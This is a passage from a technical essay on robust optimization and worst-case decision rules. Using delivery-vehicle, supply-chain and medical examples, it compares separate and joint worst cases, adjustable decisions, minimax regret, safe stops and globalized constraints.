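Now suppose the planner learns that total demand never exceeds 1.5. The two stores can no longer both need a full unit, but either one still can, so a fixed plan has to send a full unit to each, and the cost remains 600. Bertsimas and colleagues mistakenly list the worst case as a demand of 1 at both stores, which their cap excludes. The fixed plan is the same one a planner would need if that combination could happen.

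A different kind of link does lower the cost. Suppose that demand at store 2 is always between 0.5 and 0.75 units higher than at store 1. Because demand at store 2 never exceeds 1 unit, this link shrinks store 1's own range, so its demand never exceeds 0.5. The planner can then send half a unit to store 1 and a full unit to store 2, which costs 1.5 × 300 = 450, a quarter less than before.

Bertsimas and colleagues turn this into a general bound for problems where the uncertain quantities are amounts that the plan has to supply. For each constraint, divide the highest amount it can require after the link by the highest amount before. Let ρ be the smallest of these ratios and γ the largest. Under their conditions, which include a convex uncertainty set and positive costs,

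ρ ≤ (cost with the link) / (cost without the link) ≤ γ.

In the last case the ratios are 0.5 for store 1 and 1 for store 2, so the new cost must be between 300 and 600. With total demand capped at 1.5, both ratios are 1 and the cost can't change. The cap affects a fixed plan only when it is below 1. For example, a cap of 0.8 gives both stores a ratio of 0.8 and a cost of exactly 480. Even then, the plan ships 1.6 units in total, twice the stores' maximum combined demand.

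The link also doesn't force the constraints to share a worst case. Under the cap, the worst case for store 1's constraint has high demand at store 1, and the worst case for store 2's has high demand at store 2. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that constraints can have different worst cases even if they all depend on the same uncertain value, as in Policy B, where the weather alone determines both scores. They explain that the only way to guarantee a shared worst case is to combine all the constraints into one, but note the drawback that the modeller must first put them on a common scale.

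### Decisions that can wait

The fixed plan for the capped supply chain wastes goods because the planner has to decide where everything goes before the stores report their demand. In practice, a dispatcher at centre 1 might learn the demand before loading the lorries. Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues (2004) extended robust optimization to such cases in *Adjustable robust solutions of uncertain linear programs*. They call a decision adjustable if the planner can make it after the uncertain data are known, and non-adjustable if the planner has to make it before then.

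Suppose the shipments to the centres remain fixed, but those to the stores are adjustable. With total demand capped at 1.5, the planner can send one unit to centre 1 and half a unit to centre 2. If store 1 needs a full unit, centre 1 supplies all of it, and store 2 gets its half unit from centre 2. If store 2 needs a full unit, centre 1 sends it the missing half and still has half a unit for store 1, which can't need more. The shipments to the centres cost 150 and those to the stores at most 300, so the total is never more than 450.

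| What the planner knows about demand | All shipments fixed | Shipments to stores adjustable |
|---|---|---|
| Each store wants between 0 and 1 | 600 | 600 |
| Total demand is also at most 1.5 | 600 | 450 |
| Store 2 wants 0.5 to 0.75 more than store 1 | 450 | 450 |

The timing premise matters in the middle row. Separate worst cases still describe the fixed plan correctly, since it meets each store's demand in every world and costs 600. But it would be wrong to conclude that no plan can guarantee full deliveries for less. In this example, any cap between 1 and 2 leaves the fixed plan's cost unchanged but can lower the cost of an adjustable one.

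The difference can be as large as one likes. *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example with two quantities, x₁ and x₂, and one uncertain number ζ between 0 and ρ, where ρ is less than 1. *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* asks for the smallest x₁ that satisfies

x₂ ≥ ½ζx₁ + 1  and  x₁ ≥ (2 − ζ)x₂.

The constraint on x₂ is hardest to satisfy when ζ is as large as possible, and the constraint on x₁ is hardest when ζ is 0. A planner who fixes both quantities in advance has to allow for both, so x₂ must be at least ½ρx₁ + 1 and x₁ must be at least 2x₂. Substituting one into the other gives x₁ ≥ ρx₁ + 2, or

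x₁ ≥ 2/(1 − ρ).

For ρ = 0.9 this is 20, for ρ = 0.99 it is 200, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. But if the planner can choose x₂ after seeing ζ, x₁ = 4 is enough for every ρ below 1. If ζ = 0.9, the planner sets x₂ to 2.8, and the other constraint then requires an x₁ of only 3.08. The fixed plan needs a larger x₁ because it must satisfy one constraint at ζ = ρ and the other at ζ = 0, although ζ has only one value.

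Had each constraint contained its own uncertain number, waiting would have gained nothing. There would then be a world with ρ in one constraint and 0 in the other, and in that world x₁ has to be at least 2/(1 − ρ) however late the planner chooses x₂. Marandi and den Hertog prove a general theorem of this kind and credit the line of reasoning to the 2004 paper. Fixed and adjustable plans have the same best worst-case value if

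- the uncertainty is constraint-wise, and no equation in the problem depends on the uncertain data;
- the uncertainty set is convex and compact, meaning that it contains every average of its members, is bounded and includes its boundary;
- the adjustable decisions also come from a convex and compact set;
- the objective (a cost to minimize) and the constraint functions (which must be at most 0) are continuous, convex in the adjustable decisions and concave in the uncertain data.

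The proof uses independence to combine data from different constraints into one world. If no fixed plan can keep the cost at or below some target t, then every plan violates some constraint for some value of that constraint's data, counting "cost at most t" as a constraint. Compactness reduces these violations to a finite list, and convexity makes it possible to weight the items so that the weighted total is positive for every plan. The proof then takes the weighted average of each constraint's data values on the list. Because the uncertainty is constraint-wise, U contains the world made up of these averages. The conditions on the functions ensure that every plan still violates some constraint in that world, so even a planner who knew in advance that it was coming couldn't reach the target.

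When demands in the supply chain are independent, that world is the one where both stores demand a full unit. A cap on total demand rules it out, and an adjustable plan can take advantage of that.

Uncertainty that affects only the objective is automatically constraint-wise, because the constraints contain no uncertain data. For example, *Robust Market Equilibria under Uncertain Cost* (2021) reports that in a market model with uncertain costs, adapting decisions after the costs are known doesn't improve the worst case.

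The theorem doesn't cover the delivery vehicle, since the weather affects both performance and harm and U contains only two separate worlds. Even so, waiting to see the weather doesn't improve the worst case here. With a harm limit of 5, a driver who checks the road each morning could follow B when it is clear and A when it is icy. The lowest performance would be 6, the same as for A alone, and the highest harm would be 5, but performance on clear days would be 10. This fits a warning by Marandi and den Hertog that an adjustable plan with the same worst case as a fixed one may do better on average.

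The driver's morning rule is a policy, and one can compute its separate worst cases like those of any other. The timing premise therefore restricts which policies the operator compares, and a comparison that leaves out such rules may overstate how much performance the operator must give up for safety. Varagapriya's model has a similar limitation because it considers only stationary policies to keep the problem manageable. Varagapriya acknowledges that this can exclude the best policy and cites an example in which a time-dependent policy does better.

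### Scores that no world produces

A critic might still object that B's pair of fives is meaningless, because the vehicle never has a performance of 5 and a harm of 5 on the same day. Schmidt and colleagues warn that a point made of worst values can lie far from any real outcome, which seems to support the objection.

The two worst-case values are bounds, and they need not occur together. The objection would be right if they were a forecast. An engineer can design a bridge for winds of up to 150 kilometres an hour and temperatures down to −30 degrees without predicting that both will occur on the same night. If no part of the bridge has to withstand both at once, the two ratings are useful even where the extremes can't coincide. But if cold weakens a steel part that has to withstand the wind, the engineer has to consider the two together, because the safety of that part depends on their combination.

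Suppose the vehicle example had an imaginary third world in which B has a performance of 5 and a harm of 5. B's worst-case scores would stay the same, so its guaranteed performance and whether it meets a fixed limit on harm would too. Scoring the worst cases separately treats B as if this world might occur, but the extra pessimism doesn't affect the decision of an operator who needs only the two guarantees.

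The objection is right that separate worst cases lose information. A policy D whose performance and harm are both 5 on either road would have the same separate worst cases as B, so an operator who looked only at those would see no difference between them. But B performs twice as well as D on a clear road with the same harm, and equally well on ice with no harm. B is the better choice on both roads, though the operator can see this only by comparing the policies on each road.

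## Weighing harm against performance: where separate worst cases mislead

An operator with a fixed limit on harm can rely on policy B's two separate worst-case values, both of which are 5. An operator that is penalized for each unit of harm can't, because a policy's performance in a harmful world may exceed the penalty for that harm. Suppose an insurer charges the delivery company one unit of performance for every unit of harm. The penalty weight λ is then 1, and a day is worth R − C to the company.

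### A reversed ranking

Call a policy's lowest performance minus λ times its highest harm its separate score.

| Policy | Clear road: R − C | Icy road: R − C | Separate score | Joint worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 4 |
| B | 10 − 5 = 5 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 5 |

An operator who compares separate scores chooses A, by 4 to 0, even though A is worse than B in every world in U, since A is worth 4 on either road and B is worth 5. Comparing joint worst cases would lead the operator to choose B, by 5 to 4.

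This happens at any weight on harm, λ, between 1/2 and 4/3, not just at λ = 1. B is worth more than A on both roads throughout that range, but A gets the higher separate score at every λ because it has the higher minimum performance and the lower maximum harm.

The error depends on the conditions in which B does harm. Suppose that ice makes the vehicle skid, so that B has performance 10 and harm 0 on a clear road, and performance 5 and harm 5 on ice. B is then worth 10 on a clear road and 0 on ice. Its joint worst case is 0, the same as its separate score, and A is the better choice by either measure. The worst-case figures for performance and harm are still 5 and 5, so a reader who sees only those can't tell whether B is worth 5 or 0 on its worst day.

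### How large the gap can be

For any policy, let m be its lowest performance over U and M its highest harm. In any world w,

R(π,w) − λC(π,w) = (m − λM) + [R(π,w) − m] + λ[M − C(π,w)].

Neither bracket can be negative, which is why the separate score, m − λM, is never above the joint worst case. The gap between the two is

gap = min over w in U of { [R(π,w) − m] + λ[M − C(π,w)] }.

This expression measures how close any world comes to having both the lowest performance and the highest harm. If λ is positive and some world attains the minimum, as one always does when U is finite, the gap is zero exactly when both brackets are zero in the same world. Such a world is called a common worst world. A score that weighs harm against performance can therefore use separate worst cases without error only for policies that have a common worst world.

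Inserting any particular world into the braces gives an upper bound on the gap. In the world w_R where performance is lowest, the first bracket disappears. In the world w_C where harm is highest, the second one does. So

gap ≤ the smaller of λ[M − C(π,w_R)] and R(π,w_C) − m.

For the original B, the icy road gives 5 − 0 = 5 and the clear road gives 10 − 5 = 5. The bound and the actual gap are both 5. The bound is always exact when U has only two worlds, but with more it can be larger than the gap. Suppose slush gives B a performance of 6 and a harm of 4, and leaves A unchanged. B's separate worst-case figures and the bound stay the same, but the brackets add up to 1 + 1 = 2, so the gap falls to 2. B's joint worst case is now also 2, which is below A's 4, so the operator should go back to A if the worst case is what matters.

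An evaluator can compute the bound with almost no extra computation. Once a program has found the world where the policy performs worst, it can record how much harm the policy does there. It can also record how well the policy performs in the world where it does the most harm. If a report includes these two figures, readers can check whether the separate score is close enough for the decision at hand.

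Bokrantz and Fredriksson (2013), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for Pareto efficiency in robust multiobjective optimization*, argue against separate worst cases when one source of uncertainty affects several objectives together. In proton therapy for cancer, which is their application, a patient might lie a few millimetres to one side, moving the beam by the same amount relative to the tumour and the healthy organs. A plan based on separate worst cases might guard the tumour against a shift to the left and an organ against a shift to the right. Bokrantz and Fredriksson object that guarding against this impossible combination makes treatment worse under errors that can happen.

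U may omit a slow and harmful day that nobody thought to include. An engineer who thinks such a day is plausible can add it to U, where others can dispute whether it belongs. Using the separate score to guard against it means assuming such a day for every policy, with no evidence that the policy would ever have one.

### Comonotonicity and subadditivity

B's low harm on ice makes up for its slow deliveries there. *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* defines a condition, comonotonicity, that rules out this kind of offsetting. An act assigns an outcome to every state of the world. Two acts are comonotonic if the first never does better in one state than in another while the second does worse.

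We can treat the company's delivery income, R, and its insurance bill, −λC, as two acts. For the original B, income is better on a clear road and the bill is better on ice, so the acts are not comonotonic. With skidding, both are better on a clear road, so the acts are comonotonic.

The paper uses the condition to weaken a standard axiom of decision theory, under which adding the same thing to two options should never reverse a preference between them. Someone who cares about worst cases can understandably violate that axiom. Judged by lowest performance alone, A is better than B, 6 to 5. If the city charges both policies a toll of 5 on clear days only, A's lowest figure falls to 1 while B's stays at 5, because B earns 10 on clear days, so the preference reverses. The weaker axiom requires the preference to survive only if the options and the addition are all comonotonic, and a toll on clear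 days is not comonotonic with B.

Schmeidler (1986), in *Integral representation without additivity*, identified the continuous rules for which the value of a sum of comonotonic quantities is the sum of their values. Each rule is an integral based on a weight for every set of worlds, and these weights, unlike probabilities, need not be additive. For nonnegative payoffs, the rule integrates the weight of the set of worlds where the payoff is at least α, over all α from zero upwards. The worst case is the rule that gives weight 1 to U and weight 0 to any smaller set. If the lowest payoff is 5, the set is all of U for α up to 5 and smaller for any higher α, so the integral is 5. Since the worst case is one of these rules, the separate score equals the joint worst case whenever R and −λC are comonotonic.

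Comonotonicity is a stronger condition than the operator needs for a zero gap, because it restricts every pair of worlds, while the gap depends only on the worst cases. For example, we can add a clear day without traffic to the skidding version of B, with performance 12 and harm 3. Performance is better than on an ordinary clear day but harm is worse, so comonotonicity fails. The gap is still zero because ice is still the worst world for both.

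The theory of financial risk contains the same inequality. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four desirable properties of a risk measure and called a measure coherent if it has all of them. One of the four is subadditivity, which means that the risk of two positions held together is at most the sum of their separate risks:

ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

Let the risk ρ of a position be its largest loss in any world in U. This is a simple case of the scenario-based methods that Artzner and colleagues recommend as a universal way to produce coherent measures. Subadditivity means that ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). With X = R and Y = −λC, the left side is minus the joint worst case and the right side is minus the separate score. Multiplying both sides by −1 gives the inequality proved above.

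In business terms, R is what a delivery department earns and C is what a claims department pays. Under the original policy B, deliveries always bring in at least 5 and claims never cost more than 5. If each department plans for its own worst day, the company can count on only 5 − 5 = 0. If they combine their accounts, it can count on 5, because deliveries bring in 10 on the days with claims.

The shared account, however, assumes that better performance can make up for harm. Extra income on a clear day can pay for scratched bumpers, but a pedestrian whom the vehicle injures gets nothing from the extra parcels. A regulator who acts for pedestrians therefore has no reason to let deliveries offset injuries. Such a regulator would set a limit on injuries, and the joint worst case can go wrong when there is such a limit.

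### A joint score that breaks a limit

Suppose the regulator sets d = 3, which only A meets. A designer who tries to enforce the limit with a penalty might score each policy in each world by

R − λ(C − d)

and look for the policy with the highest worst case. With λ = 1, B scores 10 − (5 − 3) = 8 on a clear road and 5 − (0 − 3) = 8 on ice. A scores 6 − (2 − 3) = 7 on both. The designer therefore chooses B, which exceeds the limit by 2 on every clear day.

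B scores higher than A on a clear road, despite exceeding the harm limit, because its 4 extra units of performance outweigh its 3 extra units of harm. On ice, the formula also gives B a bonus of 3 for being below the limit, although staying below a limit ordinarily earns no reward. If the designer drops this bonus and subtracts only the harm above the limit, B's worst case falls to 5 and A's to 6, so A wins. But if B's performance on ice were 7 instead of 5, its worst case would be 7 and it would win again, even though it would still exceed the limit by the same amount on clear roads.

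Using separate worst cases in the same formula gives A a score of 7 and B a score of 5 − (5 − 3) = 3, so the designer chooses A. That is the right choice, but subtracting the excess harm doesn't guarantee it. A policy whose lowest performance was 12 and whose highest harm was 5 would score 12 − 2 = 10 and beat A despite exceeding the limit. The designer has to compare the highest harm with d directly, as an operator with a fixed limit would, then rank the policies that stay within the limit.

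A larger penalty would also work here. Once λ exceeds 4/3, the penalty for B's harm on clear roads outweighs its extra deliveries, and A has the higher joint score. But that threshold depends on the numbers for these two policies, and a designer who doesn't know it in advance can't tell whether a given λ is large enough.

### Prices and enforcement weights

The symbol λ has two uses in this literature. The insurer's λ is an exchange rate that the insurer sets from the cost of repairing damage, and it stays the same whichever policy the company adopts. The joint worst case at that rate is the value the company can count on.

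In Bossens's algorithms, λ is a setting that the program adjusts to enforce the limit. Its final value depends on d, U and the available policies, and is a poor measure of how bad the harm is. A program that adjusts λ using a policy's highest harm over U, as the R3C method does, would lower λ to zero under a limit of 6, which both delivery policies easily meet. Under a limit of 1, which neither policy can meet, it would keep raising λ indefinitely, even though a scratched bumper costs the same to repair in both cases.

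A joint score computed with a control setting is hard to interpret for the same reason. B's score of 8 in the last example doesn't correspond to any amount the operator will gain or lose.

Many operators face both a price and a limit, and they can combine the two without confusing them. Let C₁ be damage to property, which the insurer prices at λ, and C₂ the harm to people, which the regulator limits to d. The operator then wants the policy with the highest value of

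min over w in U of [R(π,w) − λC₁(π,w)]

among those for which

max over w′ in U of C₂(π,w′) ≤ d.

Property damage appears in the same world as performance, because one can pay for the other. Harm to people gets its own worst world.

### Comparing whole outcome sets

An evaluator who doesn't know how much weight to give harm relative to performance can report the full set of outcomes. From B's two pairs, (10, 5) and (5, 0), readers can compute the joint worst case using their own weight, or check whether a limit is met. The separate worst cases are enough only for checking a limit.

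Choosing between outcome sets is harder. Ehrgott and colleagues' rule keeps both A and B, as it kept all three dishes in Schmidt and colleagues' example. It can also keep options that would rank best under hardly any sensible score. Bokrantz and Fredriksson give a case with three scenarios and two quantities to minimise, in which a planner can choose any mixture of two extreme solutions, P and Q.

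| Solution | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 and 4 | 1 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| Q | 0 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 0 |

P is efficient because neither Q nor any mixture beats it. Q could beat P only if some outcome of P were at least as bad on both counts as Q's outcome of 2 and 2, but every outcome of P includes a 1. The same argument applies to every mixture, because its two values in scenario 2 are equal and above 1.

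Yet P loses to Q if the planner judges each solution by its worst scenario, using any convex score that rises when both costs rise. A score is convex if the average of two outcomes never scores more than the average of their scores. Q's worst outcome, 2 and 2, scores less than 2.5 and 2.5, the average of P's outcomes in scenarios 1 and 3. Because the score is convex, that average scores no more than the worse of the two outcomes, so P's worst case is worse than Q's.

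Bokrantz and Fredriksson respond by defining a narrower class of solutions, called convex hull efficient. Every member of this class is the best choice under some convex score, so P is not in it. A planner who thinks scenario 2 is likely may still want to keep P, because it is much the better choice in that scenario, but this reason depends on probabilities, which U does not include.

A set of permitted transition probabilities usually contains infinitely many worlds, so in practice an evaluator can publish only a sample of the outcomes or an outline of the region they fill.

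### Minimax regret

Under minimax regret, a result is bad to the extent that a policy's score in a world falls below that of the best available policy for that world. This shortfall is the policy's regret, and the rule is to choose the policy whose highest regret is lowest. Decision theorists usually trace the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972) devotes a section to "a confusion between loss and negative income", where loss means regret. Minimizing the highest negative income amounts to the ordinary worst-case rule.

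With a weight of 1 on harm, the original B is the best policy for either road, so it has no regret, while A has a regret of 1 on both. Minimax regret therefore selects B, as the joint worst case does. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain that one might prefer regret in general because a low worst-case value may mean either that the policy is poor or that the world is hard for every policy. Suppose U also contains a blizzard in which A is worth −3 and B is worth −3.5. The joint worst case now favours A, which is better by 0.5 in the blizzard, although B is better by 1 in every other case. The highest regret is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so minimax regret still selects B.

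Puppe and Schlag (2006) say the central objection to worst-case choice is that it considers only the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. John Milnor characterized the worst-case rule by a set of axioms in 1954. Puppe and Schlag show that his result still holds if the payoffs possible in different states overlap. But if some states always have lower payoffs than all the others, as the blizzard does here, a decision maker can ignore those states without violating the axioms.

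Minimax regret can select the option with the worse guaranteed outcome, as the skidding version of B shows. On a clear road, B is worth 10 and A is worth 4, so choosing A means a regret of 6. On ice, B is worth nothing and A is worth 4, so choosing B means a regret of 4. Minimax regret therefore selects B, although A guarantees the company 4 and B guarantees it nothing. This makes the rule unsuitable for a company that would go bankrupt after a day without income.

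Regret also depends on which other policies are available. Suppose the company can buy a tracked van that is excellent on ice but ruins its tracks on dry asphalt.

| Policy | Clear road: R − C | Icy road: R − C | Highest regret without the tracked van | Highest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| B with skidding | 10 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Tracked van | −5 | 8 | | 15 |

The company would never choose the tracked van, which has the highest regret of the three. But adding it as an option raises the standard on icy roads from 4 to 8, which doubles B's highest regret and makes A the recommended policy. Under a joint worst case, adding an option can't change how A and B rank, because each policy's score depends on that policy alone.

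Savage's chapter of objections includes a section headed "The minimax rule does not generate a simple ordering". Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats reversals in the ranking of two options when a third is added as the observable sign that a person faces ambiguity. That may be a good account of how people behave, but it does little to help a regulator whose ranking of two vehicles changes when a manufacturer announces a third.

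The problem grows when decisions come in sequence. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, note that it is unclear whether the menu should still include opportunities the decision maker has already given up. If the company sold its tracked van last year, it has to decide whether to keep comparing this year's policies with ones that use the van. They find that including forgone opportunities makes it possible to say when a form of consistency over time is guaranteed.

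One remedy is to measure regret against a fixed list of benchmark solutions, as *Risk management in multi-objective portfolio optimization under uncertainty* (2024) does. If the list contains only A and B, the tracked van can't affect the comparison between them. The list is then open to dispute, though, and a manufacturer could lobby for weak benchmarks.

Regret also doesn't enforce a limit on harm. According to *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015), regret usually covers uncertainty only in the objective, with the constraints known. For performance alone, the original B has a highest regret of 1, on ice, and A has a highest regret of 4, on a clear road. Choosing the policy with the smallest highest regret would therefore select B even if harm were limited to 3, a limit B breaks. Computing a second regret for harm brings back the original problem. B's harm exceeds the better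 policy's by at most 3, on a clear road, so its highest regrets for performance and harm come from different worlds.

In the preface to his book's second edition, written in 1971, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" methods of statistics. He had come to think that personal probabilities should have the central role. This criticism applies as much to the joint worst case as to regret, and it is serious for any operator with good weather records. It is weaker when an attacker chooses the world, or when nobody has data to estimate a probability.

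### What it takes to compute regret

Regret is much harder to compute than a worst-case value, for a reason closely related to the gap. Regret is the difference between two policies' scores in the same world, so one can't minimize the first score and maximize the second separately. Engelen and colleagues prove that even checking whether a given policy stays below a regret threshold is coNP-hard for a rectangular U, although the policy's worst-case value is easy to find in that case. Comparing two policies is easy if no uncertain transition affects both, because their scores can then be optimized separately.

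One of their examples also shows that testing extreme conditions may not be enough. It compares two policies whose values depend on an unknown probability x. The first is worth (1 − x)/(1 − x/4) and the second 1 − x. They differ because only the first lets the system return to the start and try again. The two values are equal at x = 0 and x = 1, but in between the first policy is better, by as much as 0.07 when x is about 0.54. A tester who tried only the two extremes would conclude that the second policy has zero regret.

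Usable methods still exist. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) derive a recursion for regret like the one for value. It gives the exact optimum if the uncertainties in different states are independent. When the uncertainties are linked, they plan over longer stretches of behaviour, which improves the solution but requires more computation.

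Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, prove that finding the best single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is NP-hard, even with a finite list of worlds. They also ask how much an operator gains by preparing several policies and choosing among them once the world is known. In their example, a rescue team trains for several possible layouts of a disaster area and inspects the site before it starts. Across their benchmark problems, adding a second policy always produced the largest fall in regret, often bringing regret close to zero. In the skidding example, likewise, a company that prepares both A and B and checks the road each morning has no regret on either road.

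Engelen and colleagues study a similar portfolio for systems that must learn which world they are in while they operate. Their example is an actuator, a device that moves a machine part, with an unknown amount of slip between 0 and 1. If the slip is p, a setting c succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². The best single setting is 1/2, with a maximum regret of 1/4. Three settings reduce the maximum to 1/16, and five to 1/64.

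These figures are for an operator who already knows which setting to use. Engelen and colleagues separately evaluate the losses incurred in finding out. For a vehicle that skids, finding out can itself cause the harm. A driver who learns that the road is icy by trying policy B has already done harm of 5.

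## When safety and performance should face different sets of worlds

A designer may want to search a wider set of worlds for harm than for poor performance. For example, everyone expects a delivery vehicle to avoid hitting people even in a blizzard, when few customers expect their parcels to arrive.

Suppose the operator adds a blizzard to U and sets a harm limit of d = 3. Policy A drives its usual road in all weather. Policy E takes the same road but parks in a blizzard, and policy F drives at walking pace every day. The figures for the blizzard and for F are invented.

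| Policy | Clear or icy road: performance | Clear or icy road: harm | Blizzard: performance | Blizzard: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| E | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Policy A breaks the limit in the blizzard. Of the other two, F has the higher lowest performance over U, 1 against 0. An operator who uses U for both scores therefore chooses F, which delivers a sixth as much as E on every ordinary day. The operator can avoid this by promising performance only in a normal range N, a smaller set inside U that contains the clear and icy roads. The requirement is then

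C(π,w) ≤ d for every w in U, and R(π,w) ≥ v for every w in N.

Policy E now wins by 6 to 1. Its harm stays within the limit in every world in U, but its scores provide no guarantee about deliveries in a blizzard.

Subtracting one of these scores from the other would be a mistake, because the result can be too optimistic. With a penalty weight of 1, E's separate score is 6 − 2 = 4, but E is worth 0 in the blizzard. The separate score can never exceed the joint worst case when both searches cover the same set, but it can when the performance search covers a smaller set.

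### What a safe stop requires

Using two sets is justified only if the system has a safe stop, an action that keeps harm within the limit when conditions become extreme. Stopping must not do serious harm itself. Extreme worlds must also be detectable, or the system can't stop when it needs to, and rare, or it will spend too much time stopped. A vehicle that can't tell a blizzard from light snow will drive into the blizzard and do harm of 6, even if blizzards are rare.

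Detection errors affect both scores. Suppose blizzards occur on one day in a thousand, and E's sensors detect 99 per cent of them but give false alarms on 2 per cent of other days. In 100,000 days, the vehicle parks on 99 of the 100 blizzard days and 1,998 of the others, so about 95 per cent of its stops are unnecessary. Even so, its average performance on ordinary days falls only from 6 to 5.88. Its expected harm in a blizzard is 0.06, well within the limit, but E would fail if the limit had to hold with certainty.

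Past frequencies don't predict which worlds will occur if an attacker chooses them. An attacker who can make the sensors report a blizzard can force the whole fleet to park in good weather. If the service matters, the designer should include that attack in N and require the vehicle to keep working during it.

The harm score can itself test whether stopping is safe if C includes harm from stopping. A vehicle that parks on a railway crossing would then fail the test over U. If C counted only collisions that the vehicle causes by moving, the same vehicle might get a perfect score.

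An aircraft can stop safely during only part of its journey. Before take-off, the crew calculates the highest speed from which they can still stop on the runway. Above that speed they normally continue, even if an engine fails. In the air, the closest thing to stopping is landing somewhere else, which requires working controls, enough thrust and an open runway. Staying in the air is therefore a safety requirement, and the designer must require it in every world in U. Arriving at the planned destination on time is a performance goal that the designer can limit to the worlds in N.

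Whether a medical device can safely stop depends on the treatment and on how long the stop lasts. Some insulin pumps suspend delivery when the patient's blood sugar falls too low, because more insulin would lower it further. A short pause is usually safe, but many hours without insulin can cause a life-threatening build-up of acids in someone with type 1 diabetes. A pump that supplies a drug to maintain a patient's blood pressure may have no safe stop, so its designer needs a backup that continues the treatment.

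A software agent may do harm by stopping partway through a transaction, such as after taking money from one account but before paying it into another. Databases prevent this by grouping steps into a unit that either finishes or is fully undone. An agent that works across several companies' websites usually can't group steps this way. If it is moving a traveller to a later flight and stops after cancelling the old ticket, the traveller has no seat. If it buys the new ticket first and then stops, the traveller has two tickets and perhaps a cancellation fee. The designer could require that at every step, in every world in U, the agent has some way of finishing or undoing the job that keeps total harm within d.

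### Performance in one world, harm in all of them

Mankowitz and colleagues give an extreme version of the asymmetry beside their R3C objective. They call it the robust constrained, or RC, objective:

maximize R(π,w₀) subject to max over w in U of C(π,w) ≤ d.

Here w₀ is the nominal world, the unaltered simulator, so N contains only that world. The program estimates future performance from ordinary transitions and future harm from the worst ones. It adjusts the multiplier λ as in R3C.

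The RC and R3C objectives can select different policies. If U contains only the clear and icy roads, the limit is 5, and w₀ is the clear road, RC selects policy B because its performance on the clear road is 10, compared with 6 for A. R3C selects A because B's performance falls to 5 on ice.

Mankowitz and colleagues recommend RC for tasks where changes in the environment should affect harm much more than return. If return hardly varies over U, performance in w₀ is close to the lowest performance, so a designer loses little by measuring only performance in w₀. The safe-stop argument is different because it allows performance to fall to zero outside N. Both arguments lead to the same formula, so someone who reads an RC score needs to know which one the designer had in mind.

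They also implement a compromise that uses the average return over several worlds, with weights the designer has to choose. With equal weights on the two roads, B averages 7.5 and A averages 6, so B would again win under a limit of 5.

### Limits that loosen outside the normal range

Ordinary robust optimization guarantees that a plan will work in every case inside the uncertainty set, but guarantees nothing outside it. Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006), in *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*, point out that including every physically possible case may produce an overly pessimistic plan or leave no feasible plan, while ignoring the extreme cases would be unwise. In their example, a communication network that handles the traffic of an exceptional event as quickly as everyday traffic would cost too much to build, but the operator still doesn't want to lose the extra calls. A reasonable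 design allows longer delays, within bounds, when traffic is unusually heavy.

They therefore let each requirement loosen in proportion to the distance between the actual world and the normal range. For performance and harm, this gives

C(π,w) ≤ d + α × dist(w,N)  and  R(π,w) ≥ v − α₀ × dist(w,N)

for every physically possible w. Inside N the distance is zero, so both promises hold in full. The constants α and α₀ are called global sensitivities. Ben-Tal and colleagues called the method comprehensive robust optimization, but later authors call it globalized.

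The safe-stop argument corresponds to setting α to zero and leaving α₀ unbounded, so that harm stays within d everywhere but performance may collapse outside N. The framework allows this because each constraint can have its own sensitivity. However, *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2006) introduces the method for "soft" constraints, where exceeding the limit is undesirable but tolerable.

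A planner can check infinitely many worlds at once when the constrained quantity is linear in the uncertain data. The planner checks that the limit holds throughout the normal range, N, and that the violation can't grow faster than α as the data move away from N. This method assumes that if a departure from N is possible, so is any larger departure in the same direction.

Suppose a high-sided van drives at a fraction x of its top speed, and its harm in a wind of w kilometres an hour is 0.1 × x × w. Harm must not exceed 3. Normal winds reach up to 50 kilometres an hour, and the worst storm on record reached 150. These figures are invented.

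| Requirement | Highest permitted x | Harm at 50 km/h | Harm at 150 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm at most 3 in winds up to 50 | 0.6 | 3 | 9 |
| As above, plus at most 0.05 of excess harm for each km/h above 50 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Harm at most 3 in winds up to 150 | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |

The globalized requirement, in the middle row, reduces the van's speed by a sixth, while enforcing the limit in every wind up to 150 reduces it by two thirds. The middle row is slightly stricter than necessary because the check treats the wind as unlimited. If the check covered only winds up to 150, x could be about 0.53. *Globalized Robust Optimization for Nonlinear Uncertain Inequalities* (2015) gives designers more freedom to choose the larger set and the measure of distance, and extends the method to nonlinear constraints.

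Whether harm of 7.5 in a storm is acceptable depends on the kind of harm. A network customer can tolerate a slower connection on an exceptional day, but a pedestrian hit by the van is injured just as badly when the wind is far outside its normal range. A designer should keep α at zero for injuries and let the van stop.

Loosening the limits also doesn't remove one source of excess caution. Bertsimas and colleagues note that globalized methods still protect each constraint against its own worst case, even when the uncertainties are linked.

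### Low pressure for the core, high pressure for the building

US nuclear rules require engineers to assume low pressure for one safety calculation and high pressure for another. In a pressurized water reactor, a broken pipe lets cooling water escape and turn to steam. The emergency core cooling system pumps in more water to cover the fuel again, while the containment, a sealed building around the reactor, holds the steam in.

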